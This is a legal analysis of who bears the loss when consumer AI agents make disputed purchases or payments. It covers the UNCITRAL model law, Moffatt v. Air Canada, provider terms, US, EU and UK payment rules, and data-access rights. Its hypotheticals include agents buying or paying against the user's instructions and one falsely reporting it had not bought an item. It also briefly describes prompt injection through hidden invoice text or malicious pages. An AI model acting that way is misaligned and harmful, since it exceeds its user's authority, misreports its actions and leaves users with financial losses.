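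### The United Nations model law

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. Without an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", and a surprising result alone does not change this.

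The shirt buyer could argue that the purpose was to find a shirt, not to buy one. The guide to the law (UNCITRAL, 2025) makes that argument difficult. Its test is who has the strongest link to the action, judged from all the circumstances, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about each step. The provider had more control over how the agent worked, but the buyer started the task and received the parcel.

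Article 8, which is optional for countries that enact the law, deals with unexpected actions. It covers errors by a person's own system, including those caused by faulty programming or outside interference, so it fits the shirt order better than section 10 of UETA does. The shop could not rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

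The buyer has a good argument on the first condition, though the provider's own warnings could weaken it. Under the guide, information the user received about how the system works may be relevant, although the guide accepts that users may not understand it. The buyer fails on the second condition because an order for one shirt looks normal. UNCITRAL also states that article 8 does not allocate the burden of proof. National law would do that, and it would probably require the buyer to prove both conditions because the buyer is relying on the exception.

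The model law does not cover the relationship between users and companies that supply automated systems as a service, so the buyer's claim against the provider would depend on other law. Further work with UNCITRAL has focused on businesses. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute, but only for contracts between companies (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

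### What Moffatt v. Air Canada decided

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake favoured the consumer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of its website, was not to give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and then claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

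In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* draws from the case a general rule that liability falls on the business that deployed the agent. This works for a company's own chatbot, but when a consumer sends an agent to a shop, the consumer may count as the one who deployed it. In the shirt dispute, the shop is in Moffatt's position because it dealt with another party's system, while the buyer, like Air Canada, is trying to avoid responsibility for what a tool did.

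The buyer's position against the provider is closer to Moffatt's. If the agent reported "I've saved the shirt and haven't bought it", and the buyer therefore missed the chance to cancel, the buyer could argue that the provider was responsible for its own system's false statement. The provider would reply that its terms warn users not to rely on such statements.

The evidence also differed. Moffatt had to prove the case on the balance of probabilities and could do so with a screenshot, because the wrong was what the chatbot said. A screenshot of the shirt buyer's chat shows what the buyer asked for, but not what the agent did at the shop. Air Canada's contract defence failed for lack of proof, because the airline did not give the tribunal the relevant parts of its contract with Moffatt.

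### What providers' terms do to a claim

If the sale stands, the buyer can try to recover the price from the provider. Visa requires companies that let agents pay to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and preserve records of the transaction, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Goodwin adds that even if a company follows these rules, customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave.

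The provider's terms are a bigger obstacle. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of its agents, which it calls dots, are "responsible for actions they take" and for transactions the agents make "on your behalf". Users must also give clear instructions, set suitable limits, review what the agents do, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas dates these duties to a revision of 30 September 2026. The shirt buyer gave a clear instruction, but the clause does not make OpenAI responsible when an agent ignores one. The buyer could still argue that a purchase they had forbidden was not made on their behalf.

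Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions" and have them accept that actions may not "operate as you intended". The terms also require consumers to cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to their use of the service. If the shop sued Anthropic over the shirt, Anthropic could try to recover its losses from the buyer. The equivalent clause in OpenAI's American terms applies only to businesses and other organisations.

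Both companies provide their services "as is", meaning without a promise of quality, and both limit their liability. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to American consumers, cap its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's cap works the same way but counts only six months of payments. A customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Either sum would cover the shirt, but less than 1% of a $31,000 sponsorship that an agent had agreed to.

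Other providers have taken a similar approach. Loyal Agents Initiative (2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, before OpenAI added its clause on dots. All four providers put the risk on the user without expressly accepting a duty of loyalty, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. For business customers, standard vendor contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees, according to an insurance industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026).

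OpenAI's two documents and Anthropic's clauses on responsibility and liability contain no term on whose records count when the user and the company disagree, so a court or arbitrator would weigh the records under the usual rules. This is of limited help to the user, because the terms are so broad that the company may not need to win a dispute about the logs. Even if a buyer proved that the agent had disobeyed, a clause would still make the buyer responsible for the agent's actions.

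### When the terms do not bind the user

Both companies acknowledge that some laws override their limits. In the EU, the most important is the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, which covers standard terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force. An annex lists terms that may be unfair to guide courts, but does not ban them outright.

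Point 1(q) of the annex concerns terms that hinder consumers from taking legal action. Its examples include terms "unduly restricting the evidence available" to the consumer and terms that shift to the consumer a burden of proof that the law would place on the other side. A consumer would have a strong argument that a term was unfair if it made the provider's own log conclusive proof of what the agent did, or if it required users to prove something that a statute required the provider to prove.

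Point 1(q) does not help when the law already puts the burden of proof on the consumer, because a term that repeats that rule does not shift the burden. Point 1(b) is a better basis for objecting to a clause like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which assigns responsibility whatever the evidence shows. It covers terms that inappropriately exclude or limit a consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly or not at all. OpenAI has separate terms for users in Europe and the UK, so a court there would not be judging the American wording.

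The UK has similar rules in its Consumer Rights Act 2015, which also prevents a business from excluding its liability to consumers for failing to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. If an agent buys something its user told it not to buy, that is some evidence that the provider was careless. It is not conclusive, because an agent could occasionally make mistakes even if its provider took every reasonable precaution.

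American law has no general equivalent of the EU's list. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, and both Proskauer and the Future of Privacy Forum mention this as a possible way to challenge providers' disclaimers. Providers cannot use their terms to remove a consumer's right under section 10 of UETA to undo an error. Stern and Greenwood regard this as strong protection for users, but it helps only those whom section 10 covers.

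Even if a court disregards the provider's terms, the shirt buyer must still prove that the provider breached a duty and that the breach led to the purchase. A buyer who cannot prove this without the provider's records loses to the provider as well as to the shop, unless another rule shifts the burden of proof.

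## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a disputed payment?

A customer who cannot win against the shop or the provider may have a better chance against the bank. In the United States, if a consumer denies authorising an electronic payment from a bank account and the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised it. But an exception for payments by someone the consumer gave access to the account may cover AI agents.

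Suppose a user gives an agent the login for a bank account and asks it to list the month's unpaid bills without paying any. The agent pays $900 on an invoice meant for somebody else. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, but the bank sees only an ordinary login and a payment.

### The bank's burden of proof

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards, cash machines and online transfers from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, administers the detailed rules, which are in Regulation E. Neither the Act nor the regulation covers business accounts or most wire transfers.

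The U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section puts the burden of proof on the bank in any court action over a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer. The bank must show that the consumer authorised the payment, so the consumer wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the bank can't show authorisation, it must prove that it met certain conditions, such as having told the consumer about the liability rules, before it can charge the consumer any of the loss.

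The CFPB's *Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. If the shirt buyer had paid by debit card, they would have trouble meeting the no-benefit condition because they received a shirt, whereas the user in the $900 example received nothing.

The exception concerns an "access device", which is a card, code or other means of making transfers from the account. If the consumer gave the device to the person who made the transfer, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Under an official comment, the consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given. A parent who lends a teenager a debit card for $20 of petrol and finds $300 missing therefore has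 no claim under the Act.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

An agent that pays a bill it was only supposed to list resembles the teenager with the card. The user chose to hand over the login, and the bank could not have known the limits. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) suggests that the usual protection may not apply to agents and consumers may be liable for their agents' costly mistakes. The association represents banks, but this is a natural reading of the official comment.

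Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the user could reply that giving software a login would not trigger the exception. But an unauthorised transfer must also come from a "person other than the consumer". If the agent is only a tool, the consumer made the payment with it and has no claim. The user could argue instead that the provider made the payment, since the agent runs on its computers, but the exception would then apply because the user furnished the login to the provider.

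Users who never gave the agent the power to pay have a better argument. Suppose the user connected the agent through a link that only let it view balances, and a fault let the agent make payments too. A view-only link can't be used to make transfers, so it isn't an access device, and the user furnished nothing that would trigger the exception. In the $900 example, however, the user handed over the full login, so a court would probably hold the user liable.

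If a court refused to apply the exception, the bank would have to prove that the agent had actual authority. That would be very hard, because the proof depends on an instruction stored in the provider's systems. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly end up bearing the cost of agents' errors. It gives the example of an agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets by mistake. Kitchen staff would notice the error, but another agent might fill the order and charge the customer.

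The burden of proof can matter even if the exception covers agents, because a bank that relies on the exception should have to show that the user gave an agent access. The bank's records may contain only a correct password and an unfamiliar network address. A user who begins a complaint with "my AI agent paid this" gives the bank the proof it was missing.

### When a third party hijacks the agent

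Hijacking can take two forms, and the user's position is stronger in the first, where a malicious web page tricks the agent into revealing the bank password and a criminal logs in and takes $900. The criminal made that transfer, and the user never furnished anything to them. The official comments also treat a transfer as unauthorised when the person who made it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The bank might object that the criminal deceived the agent and not the consumer, but the criminal had no authority either way.

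In the other version, the fake invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to pay it, and the agent does so with the access it already has. The criminal never sees the password. The bank would say that the agent made the payment and that the user had given it access, while the user would say that the criminal made the payment, using the agent as an instrument.

There is some support for considering how a payment came about, not just who made it. Under another official comment, a cash machine withdrawal is unauthorised if someone forced the consumer to make it. But no similar comment covers consumers who make a payment because a fraudster lied to them, and banks have long treated such payments as authorised. A tricked agent falls somewhere between a robbed customer and a deceived one, so it is unsurprising that lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights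 Loom* expect litigation.

The burden of proof could decide such a case. If courts treated the criminal as the person who made the payment, the bank would have to rule out hijacking to show that the user was liable. It could not do that without knowing what the agent had read, so missing records would count against the bank. If courts asked only whose access was used to make the payment, the bank would win by showing that the user had given the agent the login.

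### What the user loses from a $900 payment

The user's share of the loss depends on who made the payment and, for a stolen card or login, on when the user told the bank. The table applies the limits in the eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, assuming the bank has met the conditions for charging the user anything.

| How the $900 left the account | When the user told the bank | Most the user can lose |
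|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen login | Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| A thief used a stolen login before the user learned of the theft | 30 days after learning of it | $50 |
| A thief used a stolen login more than two business days after the user learned of the theft | 30 days after learning of it | $500, if the bank proves that prompt notice would have prevented the payment |
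| An agent used a login the user had given it, and the exception applies | After the payment, however quickly | $900 |
| The same agent paid another $900 after the user told the bank to stop it | Before the second payment | Nothing for the second payment |

Waiting more than two days to report a lost or stolen card or login can raise the user's liability to $500, but only for later transfers that the bank proves a prompt report would have stopped. The two days start when the user learns of the loss or theft, not when the payment is made. If hidden text steered the agent and nobody stole the login, the two-day period arguably never starts.

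If a user doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, the user can be liable, without any cap, for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

When the exception applies, a quick report to the bank ends it but doesn't recover the first $900. Disconnecting the agent in the provider's settings is not enough, because the law requires notice to the bank. The user can give notice by phone, in person or in writing. It counts once the user has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives the message.

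### How long the bank has, and what it cannot make customers sign away

Under Regulation E, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate after the consumer reports an error. It can take up to 45 days if it temporarily returns the disputed money to the account, though it may hold back $50 when it has reason to believe the transfer was unauthorised. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases, transfers started abroad and new accounts. For new accounts, the bank also has 20 business days instead of ten before it must temporarily return the money.

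The bank must report its conclusion within three business days of finishing its investigation and correct any error within one business day of finding it. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and, on request, provide the documents it relied on. For some transfers to a third party, the bank may limit its investigation to its own records if it has no agreement with that third party covering such transfers. Those records would not include the user's instruction to the agent, so a user who complains should send the bank the chat, although it may also prove that the user gave the agent access.

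The Act prohibits any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. Regulation E lets a bank's contract reduce the consumer's liability below the legal limits, but not increase it. A clause such as "you authorise everything your agent does" therefore can't make the user pay $900 for a transfer that the law treats as unauthorised. The clause makes little difference when the exception already makes the user liable. Such clauses matter more for business accounts, for wire transfers and for consumers who believe them and never complain.

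### Credit cards and card networks

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z set different rules for credit cards. The card issuer must prove that the cardholder authorised the use of the card, and a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is at most $50, however late they report it. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. These rules have no separate exception for furnished access.

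A cardholder may still bear the loss after setting a private spending limit. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The Alabama court held that the $50 cap on liability for unauthorized use did not protect the cardholder, because he had voluntarily allowed the associate to use the card. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to someone who stored a credit card with an agent and told it to spend no more than $30.

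Credit cards have another advantage, because the cardholder can dispute a charge before paying it. The cardholder has 60 days from the statement to write to the issuer. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. One ground for a dispute is that neither the consumer nor the consumer's "designee" accepted the goods. A buyer who refuses the shirt at the door could use this ground, though the issuer could argue that the agent was a designee and had accepted the order.

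The Consumer Bankers Association says that all the major card networks have voluntarily removed cardholders' liability for unauthorised transactions and let them reverse charges in other situations too. Merchant fees help fund these protections. The association worries that agents looking for lower costs may send payments through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency), where users may have fewer protections.

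A promise of "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions leaves open whether an agent's mistake counts as unauthorised. Visa's record-keeping rules for agents could make the mistake easier to prove, but they do not by themselves entitle the cardholder to a refund. American Express has gone further and announced cover for errors by AI agents. Such cover fills a gap in the law because it can pay for purchases that were authorised but wrong. Its value depends on which agents and errors qualify, and on whether cardholders have to prove what they told the agent to do.

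### Proving authorisation in the EU and the UK

The EU's second Payment Services Directive also puts the burden of proof on the bank. When a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. Even then, a record showing that someone used the card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain the same rule.

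The directive has no general exception for payments made with access the customer provided. The refund depends on whether the customer consented to the payment in the form agreed with the bank. If not, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, when someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. The customer must generally report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest.

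For most online payments, the bank must also check the customer's identity in two ways, for example with a password and a phone, and tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. In a European version of the example, the user would normally get a prompt on their phone to approve paying €900 to the person named on the invoice. If the user approved it without looking, the payment would probably count as authorised. If no prompt appeared because the bank did not require the check, and the payment was unauthorised, the user would bear none of the loss unless they had acted fraudulently.

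The dispute is difficult when the agent can complete the check itself, perhaps by reading the codes the bank sends. The customer could say they never consented to the payment, and the bank could reply that giving an agent both the password and the codes was grossly negligent. If the bank is right, the customer bears the whole loss, but the bank has to prove gross negligence with supporting evidence. An American bank relying on the furnished-access exception doesn't have to show that the customer was careless.

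Agent providers can also come under these rules. In the EU and the UK, a company that starts payments from customers' accounts at other banks needs authorisation as a payment initiation service. If a customer denies having authorised a payment made through such a service, the company has to prove that, for its part of the process, the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and not affected by a technical fault. This puts part of the burden of proof on the business that holds the agent's records, but it could prove all of this even if the agent had paid the wrong bill. The customer still gets the refund from the bank, which can recover it from the company if the company was responsible.

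The UK has a separate scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 for such payments within the UK. The scheme assumes that the fraudster deceived the consumer. It is unclear whether it covers payments where the fraudster deceived only the consumer's AI agent. A bank could argue both that the payment was authorised and that nobody deceived the consumer.

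### Why banks are restricting outside agents

In October 2026, major American banks said they were detecting outside agents in customers' online accounts. An Axios reporter explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the banks' terms. According to Law360, large banks are moving to keep agents out of customer accounts altogether.

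Banks have also rewritten their terms. Wells Fargo tells customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that it may treat requests from an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you", and it reserves the right to restrict or block such tools. The new agreement took effect on 24 November 2026.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, the full clause treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", even when someone has manipulated the agent through prompt injection. Customers use agents at their own risk and are solely responsible for monitoring them. They must also keep evidence that they revoked an agent's access and produce it if the bank asks. Wells Fargo's summary mentions customers' responsibility for managing access, but not this duty to keep evidence.

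The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) in force from May already treated transactions by people with delegated access as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and made customers solely responsible for them unless the law prohibited this. The November terms extend much the same treatment to software, and Faisal quotes a similar qualification, "subject to applicable law or regulation".

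That qualification matters most for the evidence of revocation. It is reasonable to ask customers to keep a copy of the message telling the bank to stop an agent, and a customer who has one will be in a much better position. But if the bank refused a refund only because the customer had no copy, it would be shifting a burden that federal law places on the bank, and a court should not allow that for a consumer account. A court may never have to decide, because Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to arbitration and has customers waive class actions. The agreement also states that there may be less discovery in arbitration than in court.

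Other banks have made similar changes. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks their agent, and also covers changes at JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens. Of these terms, a clause on hacked agents is the most likely to conflict with Regulation E, because the consumer did not give access to a criminal who steals a login from an agent. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes the banks' changes as making customers "fully liable" for their agents' incorrect transfers. This accurately describes the terms, but the law may give consumers more protection.

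The banks have some good reasons for this. A bank can't vet an agent it doesn't know about, and a criminal's automated login may look much like one by a customer's agent. In September 2026 a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The Consumer Bankers Association expects customers to turn to their banks when agents go wrong, even though the banks didn't build or choose the agents and don't hold their logs.

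Banks also have commercial reasons to block outside AI agents, since a block shields a bank's own assistant from competition as well as protecting customers from some fraud. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several of the largest American banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

Identifying agents would address the security concern more directly than banning them. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggests that digital identities for agents could solve many of the problems with rogue agents, and Wells Fargo's new terms let it require customers to register their agents. Registration would let a bank distinguish an agent from a thief and cut off the agent's access on request. It would also give the bank clear proof that the customer had given the agent access, so registered customers would find it harder to recover money lost through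 an agent's mistake.

Consumers can object that the terms make them responsible for something they can barely supervise. Experts interviewed in *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) say that people need safeguards and limits when agents can move money. A bank is well placed to provide some of these, for instance by holding an agent's first payment to a new payee until the customer confirms it. A customer who is "solely responsible" for monitoring can read the statement, but only after the $900 has gone.

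Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* (2026) criticises largely unaccountable AI decisions in finance, including those that wrongly flag legitimate transactions as fraud. A customer could lose money because the bank trusted an agent's payment, or miss a bill because the bank's software blocked the payment, and struggle to get a proper explanation in either case.

### Regulators' scrutiny of the new terms

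California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The report appeared on 8 December, two weeks after Wells Fargo's terms took effect.

California had prepared for this kind of inquiry. Rohit Chopra, a former director of the CFPB, now heads the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency, which includes its financial regulator. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), he announced in August that the agency would investigate how businesses use AI, including whether they undermine long-standing consumer protections. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 825, has also let the financial regulator take action against the banks it licenses for unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Lane, a lobbyist for California's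 banks, plays down the change because other regulators could already bring similar cases.

California has limited power over the largest banks because Wells Fargo, Citi, JPMorgan and Bank of America operate under federal charters, and federal law largely reserves their supervision to federal regulators. But in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a state's attorney general can sue such banks to enforce valid state laws. California could argue that a bank acts deceptively if its terms state that consumers must bear losses that federal law puts on the bank, even if the bank never enforces those terms. The banks would point to the words "subject to applicable law", and California could answer that few customers know what that law is.

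The federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new federal rules are unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry write private rules covering developers, merchants and banks.

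Even if California forced the banks to withdraw their terms, customers would have only the rights that existing law gives them. A user whose hijacked agent leaked a password could then rely on Regulation E without a contract term seeming to contradict it. The user whose agent paid the wrong bill would probably still lose the $900, because the exception for furnished access is in the regulation itself.

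## Which records can a user demand without going to court?

The shirt buyer can use privacy law to get part of the provider's log without suing. In the EU, the UK and California, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company has to answer within weeks, usually for free. Legislators wrote these laws to protect privacy rather than to settle disputes over purchases, so they cover information about the buyer much better than information about how the agent works.

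### What the GDPR covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request their data from any company that decides why and how to use it. Under Article 15, the company must provide a copy and say what it uses the data for, how long it expects to keep it and who has received it. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that people can normally demand the recipients' names, not just categories such as "retailers". The shirt buyer could use such a request to learn that the provider rents its model from another company.

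Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The buyer's messages qualify, and so should most of the action log, because each entry records something the software did for the buyer. The system prompt probably doesn't qualify if every user's agent gets the same text. If the provider adds the buyer's location or saved preferences to it, those parts are personal data.

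It is less clear whether a user can demand the agent's reasoning trace. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see an internal memo about their applications. The Court held that the facts about them in the memo were personal data but the legal analysis was not. A provider could argue that a trace is like that analysis. In *Nowak* (2017), however, the Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, since information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A line such as "the user needs this by Friday, so I should order now" resembles the examiner's comments. A passage comparing two fabrics has much less to do with the user, so a provider might have to hand over only part of the trace.

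The Court held in *F.F.* (2023) that the copy must also be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. This can mean providing extracts from documents, or whole documents, when people need the context to understand the data. The requirement could matter a great deal for agents, because a log entry that records a click at a certain point on the screen can't be understood without the screenshot that shows which button was there.

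The buyer can say openly that the request is for a legal claim. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient who suspected a dentist of mistakes wanted the treatment records to sue. The Court held that the first copy was free and the patient didn't have to give a reason. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Providers could use that wording against users who are gathering evidence, although preparing an honest claim hardly seems an abuse.

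### Deadlines and exceptions

The company has one month to respond. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the delay within the first month. It can also ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who sent the request. A buyer who sends the request from the account used to instruct the agent should avoid most identity checks.

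The right to a copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, which include trade secrets and other people's privacy. The GDPR's preamble says these concerns should not lead a company to refuse all information. If a screenshot shows an email from the buyer's housemate, the provider can black out the email and send the rest. It could probably also remove details of how it detects malicious web pages, since attackers could use them. A company may refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it must prove that it is.

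Article 15 covers only data the company still has, so a provider that never logged the contents of the basket doesn't have to reconstruct them. Under Article 18, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require the company to keep it even when the company no longer needs it. The buyer should ask for this at once, because some records can disappear within a month, including any copy held by the model developer.

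An employee who uses a company-supplied agent will usually have to ask the employer for the records, because the employer controls the data and the provider only processes it on the employer's behalf.

If a company refuses or ignores the request, the person can complain to a national data protection authority for free. The authority can fine the company and order it to comply. But investigations often take many months, and by then the buyer's deadline for returning the shirt or disputing the charge may have passed.

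### When must a company explain an automated decision?

A copy of the log may show that the agent clicked "buy" but not why. When a company makes a decision solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 15 also requires the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

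The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Sending a complicated formula, or a description of every step, would not be enough. One acceptable method might be to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the information was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally excluded access when disclosure would reveal one. The Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An agent's provider therefore cannot be the only judge of what is secret in a dispute with a user.

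Drivers from the UK and Portugal had already tested these rights in the Netherlands, where they sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in 2020. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled in their favour. It found that the companies made automated decisions when they allocated rides, set fares and scored drivers for possible fraud. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed decisions to shut drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but the court was not convinced that the review was much more than symbolic. It ordered both companies to explain the main factors behind such decisions and rejected their general claim of trade secrecy.

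Even then, the drivers could see passengers' ratings only in anonymised form. It had taken them three years to win a right to an explanation. Uber sent more information about the closed accounts, but in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that it still had not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties.

The shirt order may count as an automated decision, because it bound the buyer to pay, which is a legal effect, and nobody at the provider took part. The provider could answer that it decided nothing about the buyer, since the agent was only doing the buyer's shopping. That answer is weaker when the buyer had told the agent not to buy. The provider could also argue that a $30 shirt is too trivial to be covered, but the Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* proceeded on the basis that refusing a €10-a-month contract was significant enough.

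Even if the buyer won that argument, the provider might not know why its model placed the order. The provider could rerun the task without a saved note that the buyer liked quick reorders, and report whether the agent still bought the shirt. This would follow the Court's suggestion about different data, but it would have the usual limits of a rerun.

### Why the AI Act does little for a consumer

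The EU's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems, and the articles that set out this duty don't entitle an individual to see the logs. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 19, the company that puts a system on the market must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on "deployers", the people and organisations that use the system in their work.

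They don't apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly.

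Article 86 is more promising for individuals. If a deployer uses an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to ComplexDiscovery, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 may not help anyone in practice for another year. It covers only "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed Article 6(2), the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that legislators left Article 86 in force on purpose and that Annex III already lists the systems it covers. This reading gives Article 86 some effect now, but the deployer's fits the wording of the Act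 better.

Most consumer agents, such as one that shops for clothes, will remain outside these rules after 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places high-risk uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants could be high-risk, and a rejected applicant could then ask the employer for an explanation.

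The shirt buyer may also have no one to demand an explanation from. The right to an explanation applies to deployers, and the Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as sending an agent to shop for them. This exemption sensibly spares private users from having to keep logs of their own shopping.

### Access rights in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR's right of access after leaving the EU, with the same one-month deadline and possible extension. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made some changes that favour companies. They need only carry out a "reasonable and proportionate" search, and the deadline is paused while they wait for details they reasonably need to find the data. Requesting the log of one order on one day should avoid the delay that a request for "everything about me" is likely to cause.

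The Act also rewrote the rules on automated decisions. A company that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must give the person information about it, let them contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask. A British shirt buyer would face the same argument as one in the EU about whether the agent's purchase was such a decision. UK courts can take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but they don't have to follow it.

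UK law is stricter in making it a criminal offence for a company to deliberately destroy or hide information to avoid giving it to someone who is entitled to it. Deleting information on a fixed schedule is not an offence if the deletion would have happened anyway.

### Access rights in California

The United States has no general federal right of access to personal data, so Americans depend on state laws. The best known is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers a business that meets any of several thresholds, such as annual revenue above about $26.6 million. The large agent providers therefore qualify. A consumer can ask for the "specific pieces" of personal information that a business has collected about them. The business has 45 days to answer and can take another 45 if it gives notice.

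The law treats inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone as personal information. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose these inferences even if they generated them internally, though they can keep the method secret. The buyer should therefore be able to get a saved note such as "prefers fast checkout", but probably not the model's instructions for writing such notes.

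California also has new rules on automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in a "significant decision" must, on request, explain the technology's logic and how they used its output. A significant decision is one about providing or denying financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare, so a tenant rejected by software could use them. The rules don't cover the shirt buyer's unwanted purchase, and they probably don't cover the $900 bill that an agent paid by mistake, because nobody granted or refused the user a financial service.

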